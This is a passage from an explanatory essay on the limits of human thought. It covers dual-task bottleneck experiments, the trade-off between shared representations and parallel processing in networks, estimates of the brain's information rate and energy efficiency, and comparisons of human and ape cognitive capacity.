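Pashler attributes the delay to fixed architecture, but David Meyer and David Kieras attribute it to strategy and lack of practice. In *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997), they model skills as sets of rules such as "if the tone is high, say 'three'" and conclude that people can apply separate sets simultaneously. Beginners first need practice to turn verbal instructions into such rules. Practised people would still queue the tasks if the experimenter told them to answer the tone first, as happens in the standard experiment.

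Meyer and Kieras tested this with Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*. They recruited eight students and excluded one for making too many errors. The students said "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to show where a circle stood in a row. The tone and circle came at the same time, neither task had priority, and fast correct responses earned money. In the second session, doing both tasks slowed the spoken response by 121 milliseconds and the key press by 46, compared with blocks of only one task. By the fifth session, after about 2,000 trials per task, the delays had fallen to 11 and 4 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero. As with digit span, the part of the limit that practice removed is attributed to the method, which here is at least 110 of the 121 milliseconds.

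The same students then did the standard experiment, in which the tone came first and they were told to answer it first. The delay returned, and at the shortest interval they pressed the wrong key 12% of the time. Schumacher and colleagues took this as evidence that the instructions had caused the delay, since a real bottleneck should have slowed the students in the earlier sessions too. Pylyshyn's test supports the same conclusion, because goals should not affect fixed architecture.

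However, a strict bottleneck, which allows only one choice at a time, could produce both results. Suppose that recognising the tone takes 250 milliseconds, recognising the circle's position takes 130, and each choice takes 50, with the movements bringing the totals to 450 and 280, close to the students' times. When both signals come at once, the key choice runs from 130 to 180 milliseconds and the spoken choice from 250 to 300, so the bottleneck causes no delay. If the circle comes 50 milliseconds after the tone and its response must come second, the person has recognised its position by 180 but cannot choose a key until the spoken choice ends at 300. The same bottleneck then delays the key choice by 120 milliseconds.

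Schumacher and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran a third experiment with 11 new students and a confusing assignment of keys, which made the two tasks about equally slow. After six sessions, doing both tasks at once slowed five students by only 14 milliseconds on average, two by a moderate amount, and four by 171 milliseconds. They attribute the differences to daring and cautious ways of scheduling the tasks. But the students who were slower on single tasks also tended to lose more time, which would happen if their choices took longer and overlapped more often.

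### A bottleneck that practice hides

Even in the five fast students, a bottleneck might remain but cost too little to notice. Suppose that the two tasks reach the choice stage between 0 and 150 milliseconds apart, with every gap equally likely, and that whichever comes second waits. If each choice takes $c$ milliseconds, up to 150, the average wait is

$$\frac{1}{150}\int_0^c (c-g)\,dg = \frac{c^2}{300}$$

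where $g$ is the gap. With choices of 150 milliseconds, the wait averages 75. If practice cuts each choice to 50, it averages about 8, divided between the two tasks. A threefold improvement in choosing makes the delay nine times smaller, without any parallel choosing. The near-disappearance of the delay therefore shows that the bottleneck need not cost much, but not that it is gone.

*Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) reports two later experiments that reduced confounding effects in earlier work. They still found a statistically significant delay, which the paper attributes to a structural limit. *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?* (2006) gave the standard experiment to people who had already practiced doing two tasks at once. A little interference remained in all four experiments, but without signs of a bottleneck. Other things, such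 as having to stay prepared for two tasks, can also slow a person down.

### Two recent training studies

Two studies that universities publicised in 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Torsten Schubert, Roman Liepelt and Tilo Strobach wrote one, which Carrier Management (2026) dates to 2025. Patrick Cox, Maximilian Riesenhuber and colleagues published the other in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* in June 2026.

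For *Extensive experience remodels neural task circuitry to increase automaticity of categorization* (2025), Cox, Scholl and colleagues trained 11 adults to sort morphed pictures of cars into two arbitrary categories. Each adult did more than 30,000 trials in an app over five to ten weeks. The team measured brain activity after about 4 hours of training and again after about 16 more. At first, the sorting took place in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that people use for deliberate decisions, and the visual areas distinguished only the shapes of the cars.

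After the long training, an area in the temporal cortex that helps people recognise objects itself distinguished the categories. According to Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills*, this signal appeared in under 200 milliseconds, probably before the frontal regions had done much. Activity in the visual areas became less closely linked to activity in the prefrontal cortex and more closely linked to activity in areas that control movement. The more the link to the prefrontal cortex had weakened, the better people could sort cars while watching for coloured disks at the edge of the screen.

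In Georgetown University's *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking* (2026), Riesenhuber describes this as remodelling the brain's architecture. This report doesn't treat circuits that a few weeks of practice can change as fixed architecture, so it attributes his result to the method. The evidence linking the brain change to multitasking is also weaker than the evidence for the change itself. In a sample of 11, a correlation must exceed about 0.6 to reach the usual threshold for significance, and such estimates are imprecise. The correlation also doesn't prove that the rewiring caused the improvement, since practice could have produced both. According to ScienceAlert's *Your brain really can learn to multitask and scientists just revealed how*, the study needs to be replicated in larger groups.

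Schubert's team used tasks much closer to Schumacher's. According to Scientific Frontline's *Psychology* (2026), participants in three experiments indicated the size of a circle with the right hand while saying whether a tone was high, medium or low. They practised for up to twelve days and became faster and more accurate at both. When the experimenters then changed the tasks slightly, errors and response times rose. Schubert and his colleagues conclude that the mental processes still did not run fully in parallel, and that practice had ordered them so that they no longer interfered with each other. The formula above predicts this. If a small change makes each choice take 150 milliseconds again instead of 50, the average wait rises from about 8 milliseconds to 75.

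The conclusions conflict more than the data do. Schubert's participants had to choose two responses at nearly the same moment, which is when a bottleneck should appear. Cox's participants sorted cars and watched for disks, and according to Pashler, people can look for a familiar target while choosing a response to something else. Cox's participants could therefore have improved because sorting occupied the bottleneck for less time, without making two choices at once. The two teams also measured different things. Cox and his colleagues recorded where in the brain the sorting happened and how well people did with a second task, while Schubert and his colleagues inferred the order of mental steps from response times and errors.

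Schubert's result also doesn't rule out a bypass around the prefrontal cortex. A circuit trained on one exact task may not handle a changed version, so the person would return to slower, more general processing and the delay would reappear. The studies also differed in practice time, with up to twelve days in one and five to ten weeks in the other. Scientific Frontline doesn't report how many people took part in Schubert's study, so it is unclear whether its sample was larger than Cox's 11.

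A direct test would take people who had sorted cars for ten weeks, give them a second task that required an equally urgent choice, and vary the interval between the two tasks. If their sorting bypasses the bottleneck, making the car choice harder should not delay their response in the second task.

Practice may also help in ways other than the bypass. *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity* compared people who had practised multitasking with an active control group, and linked the benefit of practice to connections between the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, and a frontal area involved in preparing movements.

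### Why a network might be better off with a queue

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues give a third explanation. A network that uses the same internal representations for several tasks learns them faster, but the tasks interfere when it runs them together. On this account, the brain has to queue tasks because it shares representations between them to learn faster.

Consider a network with two inputs, a written letter and a spoken letter, and two outputs, speech and typing. The only letters are A, coded as $+1$, and B, coded as $-1$. Both inputs feed a single shared unit:

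$$h = g_w x_w + g_s x_s$$

Here $x_w$ is the written letter and $x_s$ the spoken one. Each switch, $g_w$ or $g_s$, is 1 when the current task uses its input and 0 otherwise. An active output produces A if $h$ is positive and B if $h$ is negative.

To read aloud, the network turns on the written input and the speech output, so $h = x_w$. To take dictation, it turns on the spoken input and the typing output, so $h = x_s$. It answers correctly in both cases. If it does both tasks at once, $h = x_w + x_s$. When both letters are A, $h$ is 2 and both outputs are correct. When the written letter is A and the spoken letter is B, $h$ is 0. Swapping the letters reverses both correct answers but leaves $h$ at 0, so nothing that receives only $h$ can tell the two cases apart. With random letters, the two letters differ on half the trials and the network can only guess on those, so it gets each task right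 75% of the time. If it does one task after the other, it is always right but takes twice as long.

Giving each task its own unit would remove the conflict, but the network would lose the learning advantage of sharing. The two inputs and two outputs allow four tasks: reading aloud, copying text, taking dictation and repeating what one hears. The shared network has only four links, and it learns all of them from the first three tasks, so it can then repeat spoken letters without practice. With a separate unit for each task, there are eight links, and the fourth task has to be learned from scratch. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the shared network would have 20 links to learn, compared with 200 for separate units.

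The argument applies to both neurons and computer chips, because any network in the same internal state in two situations will respond the same way to both. Adding a hundred more units that compute the same $h$ would not help, since they would all be at 0 at the same time. Musslick, Cohen and their colleagues found in simulations that the number of tasks a network can run at once falls as the tasks share more representations and barely depends on the network's size.

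A network can avoid this problem by coding the two inputs differently. If $h = 2x_w + x_s$, each of the four combinations of letters has its own value: 3, 1, −1 or −3. But the typing output learned from copying to type A whenever $h$ is positive, and that rule now fails for dictation. At −1 the written letter is B and the spoken letter is A, so the network types B when it should type A. It would have to learn a new rule for typing, which would lose part of what sharing had saved. The trade-off therefore applies to networks whose tasks use the same code in the same way, not to every network that reuses some of its units.

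*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) argues that networks tend towards sharing between tasks without being designed to, because ordinary learning picks up structure the tasks have in common. The best amount of sharing depends on how often the environment rewards doing tasks at the same time. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) demonstrates the trade-off in deep convolutional networks, which are often used to recognise images. Earlier studies had found it only in small networks with simple tasks. The researchers could control how much the tasks shared by training the network on them one at a time or together.

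Human typists fit the pattern. Shaffer reported in 1975 that copying a text while repeating spoken words is relatively easy to learn, but reading aloud while typing from dictation is much harder. Both pairs use the eyes, ears, fingers and voice. In the easy pair, written words go to the fingers and sounds go to the voice, so each task can use its own representations. In the hard pair, both tasks must convert between written and spoken forms, and they compete for the same representations.

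A tone task and a key task have different inputs and outputs, so it is less obvious what they would share. Musslick and Cohen's *A Mechanistic Account of Constraints on Control-Dependent Processing* examines how sharing combines with conflict between tasks and with activity that persists after a task ends. If the first task leaves a trace in a shared unit, the second has to wait for it to fade. A trace that fades exponentially with a time constant of 100 milliseconds takes about 230 milliseconds to fall to a tenth of its strength, which would be a delay of roughly the right size. Unfamiliar tasks may all pass through a general-purpose code in the prefrontal cortex, and the early scans in Cox's study are compatible with this. But neither those scans nor the toy network proves that such a code causes the standard delay.

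If it does, the limit comes partly from the problem and partly from the production method. Within one network, the conflict between sharing and parallel work is a problem limit. How much the tasks share depends on the production method, because training can separate them. In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues treat the choice between shared and separate representations as a rational one. Separation can take a lot of training. Cox's participants needed about 16 hours of further practice, or 57,600 seconds. If a separate circuit saves 0.3 seconds each time a person does two tasks together, they would have to do so 192,000 times to recover the time spent training. For most pairs of tasks, the best program for a human brain may be to do one task after the other.

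A computer can avoid training a second network by copying the one it has already trained. One copy of the letter network can read aloud while another takes dictation, and both use links that only one had to learn. The second copy needs more hardware but no more practice. People cannot copy a learned skill into a spare part of the brain, so they have to train the second circuit from experience.

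## The speed, energy use and size of the brain

Researchers compare the speed of activities as different as typing and card games by converting it into bits per second. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and three bits settle a choice among eight equally likely options. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion bits per second. Even world champions stay close to 10, which makes this rate one of the best candidates for a limit of the brain. Other candidates come from the physics of neurons, which send slow, noisy signals and share a power supply of about 20 watts.

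### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister begin with a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters per word, that is 10 keystrokes per second. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.75 bits and the typist would reach 48 bits per second. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average:

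$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down drastically when they copy random letters. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist might type any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

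The fingers might be what slows a typist down, so Zheng and Meister also look at memory contests, which separate taking information in from acting on it. In "Speed Cards", contestants look through a shuffled deck of 52 cards and reproduce its order several minutes later. A deck has $52! \approx 2^{226}$ possible orders, so its order contains 226 bits. The record holder in 2018 looked at the cards for 12.74 seconds, which gives

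$$\frac{226\ \text{bits}}{12.74\ \text{s}} \approx 18\ \text{bits/s}$$

In another event, the record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from laboratory studies, sports and everyday skills:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Choosing a response to a signal | about 5 |
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
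| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore a rough average, and some activities are three to five times faster. Part of the variation comes from different ways of measuring information. People understand speech about as fast as others produce it, yet the table lists 13 bits per second for listening and 39 for speaking. The listening figure assumes 1 bit per letter, while the speaking figure comes from a study that measured the information in each syllable.

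The rate also varies little as the number of options grows. In 1952 Hick found that people's reaction times rise with the logarithm of the number of options $n$, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts:

$$T = a + b \log_2 n$$

At 5 bits per second, $b$ is 0.2 seconds. Going from two options to four adds 0.2 seconds, and so does going from four to eight.

The memory contests are much better evidence of a brain limit than a few hours of n-back training, because the contestants choose their own techniques and compete on speed. None of the records that Zheng and Meister cite reaches 20 bits per second. S.F. reached a similar rate when he recalled 11 digits presented at five per second, taking in about 17 bits per second for two seconds.

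### A lifetime in two gigabytes

A light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second. Each eye has 6 million cones, which together can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. Human behaviour has an information rate of 10 bits per second, so the senses deliver roughly 100 million times as much information as people use. Zheng and Meister say this ratio may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

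However, Zheng and Meister calculate the two sides of that ratio differently. For the typist, they subtract everything a reader could have predicted. For the eye, they add up the capacities of all the cones, although neighbouring cones mostly receive similar light. Much of the difference disappears before the signal leaves the eye. They estimate that the optic nerve can carry at most 100 million bits per second, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of 10 million based on recordings from guinea pigs. Even with the lower estimate, a factor of a million remains to be explained.

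At 10 bits per second, 16 waking hours a day for 80 years add up to

$$10 \times 57{,}600 \times 365 \times 80 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{10}\ \text{bits} \approx 2\ \text{gigabytes}$$

Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes over 100 years. Ten thousand hours spent mastering a field would come to 45 megabytes. The brain's roughly $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, could store some 50 terabytes at 5 bits each. If these figures are right, limited memory capacity isn't why people need years to master a field. Slow intake could be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why experts need as many hours as they do.

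The total assumes that people learn nothing beyond what they could act on. Zheng and Meister defend this assumption with experiments on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a world in which line orientations spanned only about 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning that change takes $\log_2(180/40) \approx 2$ bits. But this calculation covers one simple statistic, and an animal may learn many others without acting on them.

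Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physics of brains and computers, estimates that the senses deliver about a million bits per second even after compression, or $10^{15}$ bits over a billion seconds of life. He also puts the capacity of the synapses at about $10^{15}$ bits and doubts that the match is a coincidence. By his estimate, the information from a lifetime fills the brain's memory, while by Zheng and Meister's it takes up less than a ten-thousandth of it. Behavioural tests can hardly settle which estimate is right, because people can report what they have stored only at the slow rate of behaviour.

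### What the estimate leaves out

According to Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski accept in a published reply to Zheng and Meister that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They argue that this control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person processes. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but expected much higher rates if walking were counted.

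Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, offers a rough calculation. It takes 14 major joint groups with ten possible positions each and records them ten times a second. Describing the posture then takes

$$14 \times \log_2 10 \times 10 \approx 465\ \text{bits/s}$$

This estimate treats every posture as equally likely, a mistake that Zheng and Meister avoid for typing. A person's posture now strongly predicts their posture a tenth of a second later. If posture were as predictable as English text, the estimate would fall to about 100 bits per second, still ten times the rate for deliberate behaviour.

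Whether such movements count depends on the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove per second. Pressing a different key changes the outcome, but pressing the same key harder does not. Deliberate choices are what matter for human intelligence, so the critics narrow the claim without refuting it. But their point also means that the brain can handle far more than 10 bits per second when it controls the body.

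Individual neurons are fast enough too. A neuron conveys about 2 bits with each pulse, so a single neuron in the cortex that fires a few times a second transmits about 10 bits per second. One simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of how monkeys make decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Zheng and Meister conclude that nobody has identified a scarce resource in the brain that would force people to think so slowly. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* derives a pattern like Hick's law from the way neurons encode information in their firing rates. Its simulations show that this encoding could produce the pattern, but not that it produces the low rate.

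The rate may be low because people handle tasks one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be much smaller if the brain could run 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each. If Musslick and Cohen's theory is right, the rate is low because tasks share representations, which helps people learn quickly, and training could raise it for tasks that use separate representations. The typists who copied a text while repeating spoken words would have reached about 23 bits per second if they kept up the speeds in the table for both tasks. This is more than twice the usual 10 bits per second, but far below the rate of 1,000 parallel thoughts.

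A faster output channel would provide another test. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink should overcome the slowness of communicating through the fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that a brain implant would still carry only about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. So far, implants are slower than the parts of the body they bypass. One decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decodes speech at up to 62 words per minute, half the speed of the typist. They therefore provide little evidence of how fast a person could think with a perfect connection.

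### Faster, smaller or more neurons

If the brain's organisation wastes most of its neurons' capacity, better neurons alone might not make people think faster. They could still make a more capable brain possible, though physics imposes several trade-offs.

Signals travel between neurons along fibres called axons. At 100 metres per second, about the maximum for an axon, a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light covers the same distance in 0.5 nanoseconds, 3 million times faster. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of width. If these relationships held for large changes, signals ten times faster would need axons 100 times wider, which would use 100 times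 the energy and take up 10,000 times the volume.

Signal travel is only part of the delay, because a neuron also has to gather its inputs before it fires. Cannell estimates that a whole step, from one group of neurons to the next, takes about 10 milliseconds. At that speed, the brain can take about 50 steps in a row in half a second. It can do a lot in parallel at each step, but a procedure that needs 1,000 steps in sequence would take 10 seconds. Better teaching can supply procedures with fewer steps, but it can't remove this limit, which applies to every program the brain could run.

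Making neurons smaller would bring them closer together and shorten the delays, but smaller neurons are noisier. A neuron generates its pulses with ion channels, proteins that open and close to let charged atoms through the cell membrane. Heat alone can open a channel, so a neuron depends on many channels acting together. The noise relative to their combined signal falls with the square root of the number of channels, so a neuron with a hundredth as many channels is ten times noisier.

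Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated how thin an axon can get. At a diameter of 150 to 200 nanometres, an axon has so few ion channels that one opening by accident can set off a pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably fire about six accidental pulses per second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than 100. Heat would open stiffer channels less often, but the neuron would have to spend more energy to open them. Laughlin concludes that axons in the cortex are close to the physical limit.

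Noise therefore explains why neurons can't shrink much further, but it doesn't explain slow thought well. Zheng and Meister point out that a single optic nerve fibre can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond, and that the activity of one neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as well as the monkey itself can.

A brain could also grow by adding neurons, but these need wiring. To connect every neuron directly to every other, a brain with $N$ neurons would need $N(N-1)/2$ connections, so doubling the neurons would require about four times the connections. Real brains leave out most of these links and group neurons into densely connected modules, but the axons between modules still get longer as brains grow, and they don't thicken enough to keep signals from taking longer to arrive. From small species to large ones, the volume of wiring grows faster than the volume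 of the tissue that does the computing. If the bundle of axons between the two hemispheres grew enough to keep them as well connected and as quick to communicate as in a small brain, the bundle would push the hemispheres so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

Leaving out connections may also reduce ability. Edward Bullmore and his colleagues tested 29 healthy people and found that those with the most direct and fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it is what one would expect if wiring limits thought.

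The brain runs on about 20 watts. It makes up 2% of a person's weight and uses 20% of the energy they spend at rest. In the cortex, about four fifths of the energy goes to communication. Levy and Calvert estimated in 2021 that communication there uses 35 times as much energy as computation. Both figures can be right if most of the remaining fifth keeps the cells alive.

The cost of communication favours slow signals. According to Xie and Alanwar, an axon's volume and energy use rise with the square of the rate at which it transmits information. If $k$ axons share a total rate $r$, their combined cost is proportional to

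$$k \left(\frac{r}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{r^2}{k}$$

Two axons running at half the rate together use half as much energy as one running at the full rate. A brain with little energy to spare therefore does better with many slow axons than with a few fast ones, as long as the work can run in parallel.

These trade-offs make it hard to improve a brain by changing one thing at a time, but they do not set a fixed limit. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light and expects diminishing returns instead. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at the University of Bremen, notes that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events, which suggests that evolution has little left to improve there. His observation concerns what evolution can do with neurons,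 but engineers can start again with different parts instead of building on existing ones, as evolution must.

### The distance to the physical floor

Physics sets a minimum energy for computing in any material. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature $T$ releases heat of at least

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. With 20 watts, a brain could therefore erase up to $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second, or 78 billion per neuron, as *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates. A typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10. Measured by the messages its neurons send, the brain uses billions of times more energy than the minimum.

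Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo come to almost the opposite conclusion in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. As Wang (2026) explains in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, Ma and Guo model the brain as interconnected spheres of neurons, arranged to use as little energy as possible. They estimate that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communicating, only 1.26 times its theoretical minimum, the Landauer limit, which they put at 2.37 watts. They call this limit a rough reference.

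The two results differ because they count different things. Ma and Guo assume that each new stretch of electrical activity erases the information in the previous one. For the brain's total to reach 2.37 watts at the minimum energy per bit, each of its 86 billion neurons would have to erase about 9 billion bits per second, and almost none of that information reaches another neuron as a message. The brain uses close to the minimum possible energy if the fine detail of its electrical activity is part of the computation. If only the messages matter, a different machine could in principle do the same work with far less energy.

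The floor itself holds only under certain conditions, which Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, spell out. A machine has to reuse its memory, return to a standard state and store its bits reliably. If it receives blank memory for free, it can record information with almost no heat, because the cost of blanking the memory falls outside the account. For a machine that does reuse its memory, the information $\Delta I$ that it learns about its environment obeys

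$$\Delta I \le \frac{Q}{k_B T \ln 2}$$

where $Q$ is the heat it gives off. The 2 gigabytes in Zheng and Meister's lifetime would need at least $5 \times 10^{-11}$ joules. A brain running at 20 watts for 80 years uses $5 \times 10^{10}$ joules, or $10^{21}$ times as much. Most of that energy pays for things other than learning, so this is not a fair measure of the brain's efficiency, but it does rule out the Landauer limit as the reason people learn so slowly.

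### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell argues that the Landauer limit is too low a standard, because a practical computer has to be reliable and move its bits. A switch that uses energy $E$ fails with a probability of about $e^{-E/k_B T}$. At the Landauer limit this probability is one half, which makes the switch useless. An error rate of one in a million requires about 20 times the energy of the Landauer limit.

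For wires, Cannell estimates a cost of about $10^{-19}$ joules per bit for every nanometre a reliable signal travels. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, or $10^{18}$ nanometres, and he assumes that it carries 10 bits per second on average:

$$10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}} \times 10^{18}\ \text{nm} \times 10^{-19}\ \tfrac{\text{J}}{\text{bit} \cdot \text{nm}} = 1\ \text{watt}$$

He adds up to 1 watt for the synapses, which he treats as multipliers with up to 8 bits of precision. This gives a minimum of about 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts he assumes the brain uses. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible for its size. A smaller brain would use less energy on wiring but would be harder to cool. At a tenth of the width and the same power, 100 times as much heat would pass through each square centimetre of its surface.

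On Cannell's account, the brain is slow because running faster takes more energy. The same circuits would need about 10 kilowatts to run 1,000 times faster. With only 10 watts, a designer has to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one, and Cannell thinks the large one makes a better learner.

The estimate for wires is open to doubt. A standard copper network cable carries 10 billion bits per second over 100 metres with about 2 to 5 watts at each end. That comes to at most $10^{-20}$ joules per bit and nanometre, a tenth of Cannell's figure for reliable signals. Such a cable is far too thick for a brain, but it shows that his figure isn't a physical limit for wires in general.

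Even if the brain is as efficient as Cannell thinks, that does not limit how much a machine can do, because the brain runs on 20 watts and a machine can use megawatts. One megawatt would power 50,000 brains. With that much power, a machine that needed 100 times as much energy as a brain for the same work could still do the work of 500 brains. Engineers can also keep adding hardware, while the brain has to fit inside the skull, as *Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence* notes.

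Cannell replies that more power would produce more minds rather than faster ones. A graphics processor from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory the network needed. About 1,000 processors together could hold the network, and they would run 1,000 copies of it side by side, each at the brain's speed. This argument applies to the processors of the time, which had to move data between memory and processor. By Cannell's own figures, hardware that computed where it stored its data, as the brain does, could run a single mind 1,000 times faster on 10 kilowatts. It would give off about as much heat per square centimetre as those graphics processors, which engineers already knew how to cool.

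Cannell's argument also takes the brain's operations as given. He compares the brain with other machines that have as many synapses, as much wiring and the same precision, and leaves open whether intelligence needs all of these. He recognises one clear exception, the multiplication of large numbers, for which he considers the brain's circuits quite inefficient. A pocket calculator multiplies two four-digit numbers on a tiny fraction of a watt, using a short procedure that a person could follow on paper.

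## Larger brains: humans compared with other apes and with each other

A chimpanzee could not learn that written procedure for multiplying, even from a patient teacher. Its neurons have the same physical limits as a person's, including slow axons and noisy ion channels, so the difference must come from the size or organisation of the brain, or from what each species learns and from whom. Brains differ far more between species than any experiment could make them differ between people. But upbringing usually differs too, because very few apes grow up with teachers and a language.

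### A general rise in capacity

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that evolution raised one general quantity, *information capacity*. This is the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. On their account, a genetic change gave the cortex more neurons, which let every part of the mind handle more information. They think this increase led to new abilities in language, social reasoning and tool use, without a special device evolving for any of them.

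If humans differ from other animals only in degree, other animals should partly succeed at the tasks that supposedly define humans, and they often do. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only the children, who were three to four years old, learned all three stages.

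Cantlon and Piantadosi also describe a bonobo and a child who had similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 morphemes (the smallest meaningful units of language) to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood more than it produced. It could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", so it used word order. It had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has simple grammar but two objects to remember. This was only one animal and one child, but the comparison is valuable because a large gap remained after roughly the same training.

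The theory also predicts that other animals will do worse than humans on simple tests that have nothing to do with language or social life. In one test, the subject has to pick the odd object out of three. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to get 90% right and monkeys needed 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. In another test, people learned to tell sequences apart in 30 trials and macaques in 400. Memory for a list of items fades about three times faster in monkeys than in people, and about three times faster in pigeons than in monkeys.

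These figures do not measure capacity alone, because the species come to the task with different knowledge. A four-year-old has played sorting games, may know the word "different", and can guess that the experimenter has a rule in mind. Some of the child's elevenfold advantage over the chimpanzee may therefore come from an inductive bias learned from other people. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge the related problem that people can remember more by recoding what they see into words or rules. By the end of his training, S.F.'s digit span would have suggested a difference in capacity as large as one between species, although his short-term store had not grown.

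### How more memory makes new rules learnable

The third prediction is that a small increase in capacity can produce a new kind of ability. For example, a learner who can hold only three items in memory can't see that the pair AB repeats, because the repetition takes four items (ABAB).

Cantlon and Piantadosi make this precise with a model that searches for the shortest program that generates the data it is given. Suppose, as a simplification, that each symbol, number or operation in a program takes one unit of memory. The program "repeat (pair A B) 3" then takes five units, while ABABAB takes six. For ABAB, the program still takes five units but the string takes only four, so the learner does better to memorise the string. From six items on, the program is shorter, and it stays at five units however long the sequence gets. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's own model, which has more operations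 and measures program length differently, patterns become detectable once memory exceeds four or five items.

Children's development is compatible with this. Young children struggle with four-term analogies such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar." Between the ages of three and five, children also begin to understand that someone else can hold a false belief. The number of relations a child can handle at once accounts for 80% of the age-related differences on tests of this understanding, even when that number is measured with tasks that don't involve thinking about other minds. But children also learn a great deal of language in those years, so the correlation doesn't prove that a growing memory causes the change.

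Cantlon and Piantadosi also use results from the theory of computation. Suppose that a computer may use $s(n)$ cells of working memory on an input of $n$ symbols. If $s(n)$ grows more slowly than $\log \log n$, the computer can recognise only patterns that a fixed number of memory states can handle. It can check that A and B alternate, but not that a string of any length contains some number of As followed by exactly as many Bs. More generally, the *space hierarchy theorem* states that, for well-behaved functions $s_1$ and $s_2$,

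$$\frac{s_1(n)}{s_2(n)} \to 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{SPACE}(s_1) \subsetneq \text{SPACE}(s_2)$$

where $\text{SPACE}(s)$ is the set of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to $s(n)$. With memory that grows faster, it can solve problems that were out of reach before.

The theorem supports their case less well than the model does. It compares memories that grow at different rates as the input gets longer, and doubling a memory doesn't change its rate of growth. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that evolution doubled human capacity, but under the theorem that would make no new problems solvable. The argument about short sequences doesn't have this weakness. Each pattern becomes visible only at a certain length, and a mind whose memory falls just below that length will miss it however good its teachers are, unless they supply a symbol that packs several items into one,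 as the tokens may have done for the chimpanzees.

### Symbols or culture

Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022), in *Symbols and mental programs*, propose that humans became able to combine discrete symbols into mental programs and to nest these programs inside one another. On their account, separate brain circuits do this for language, mathematics, music and shapes.

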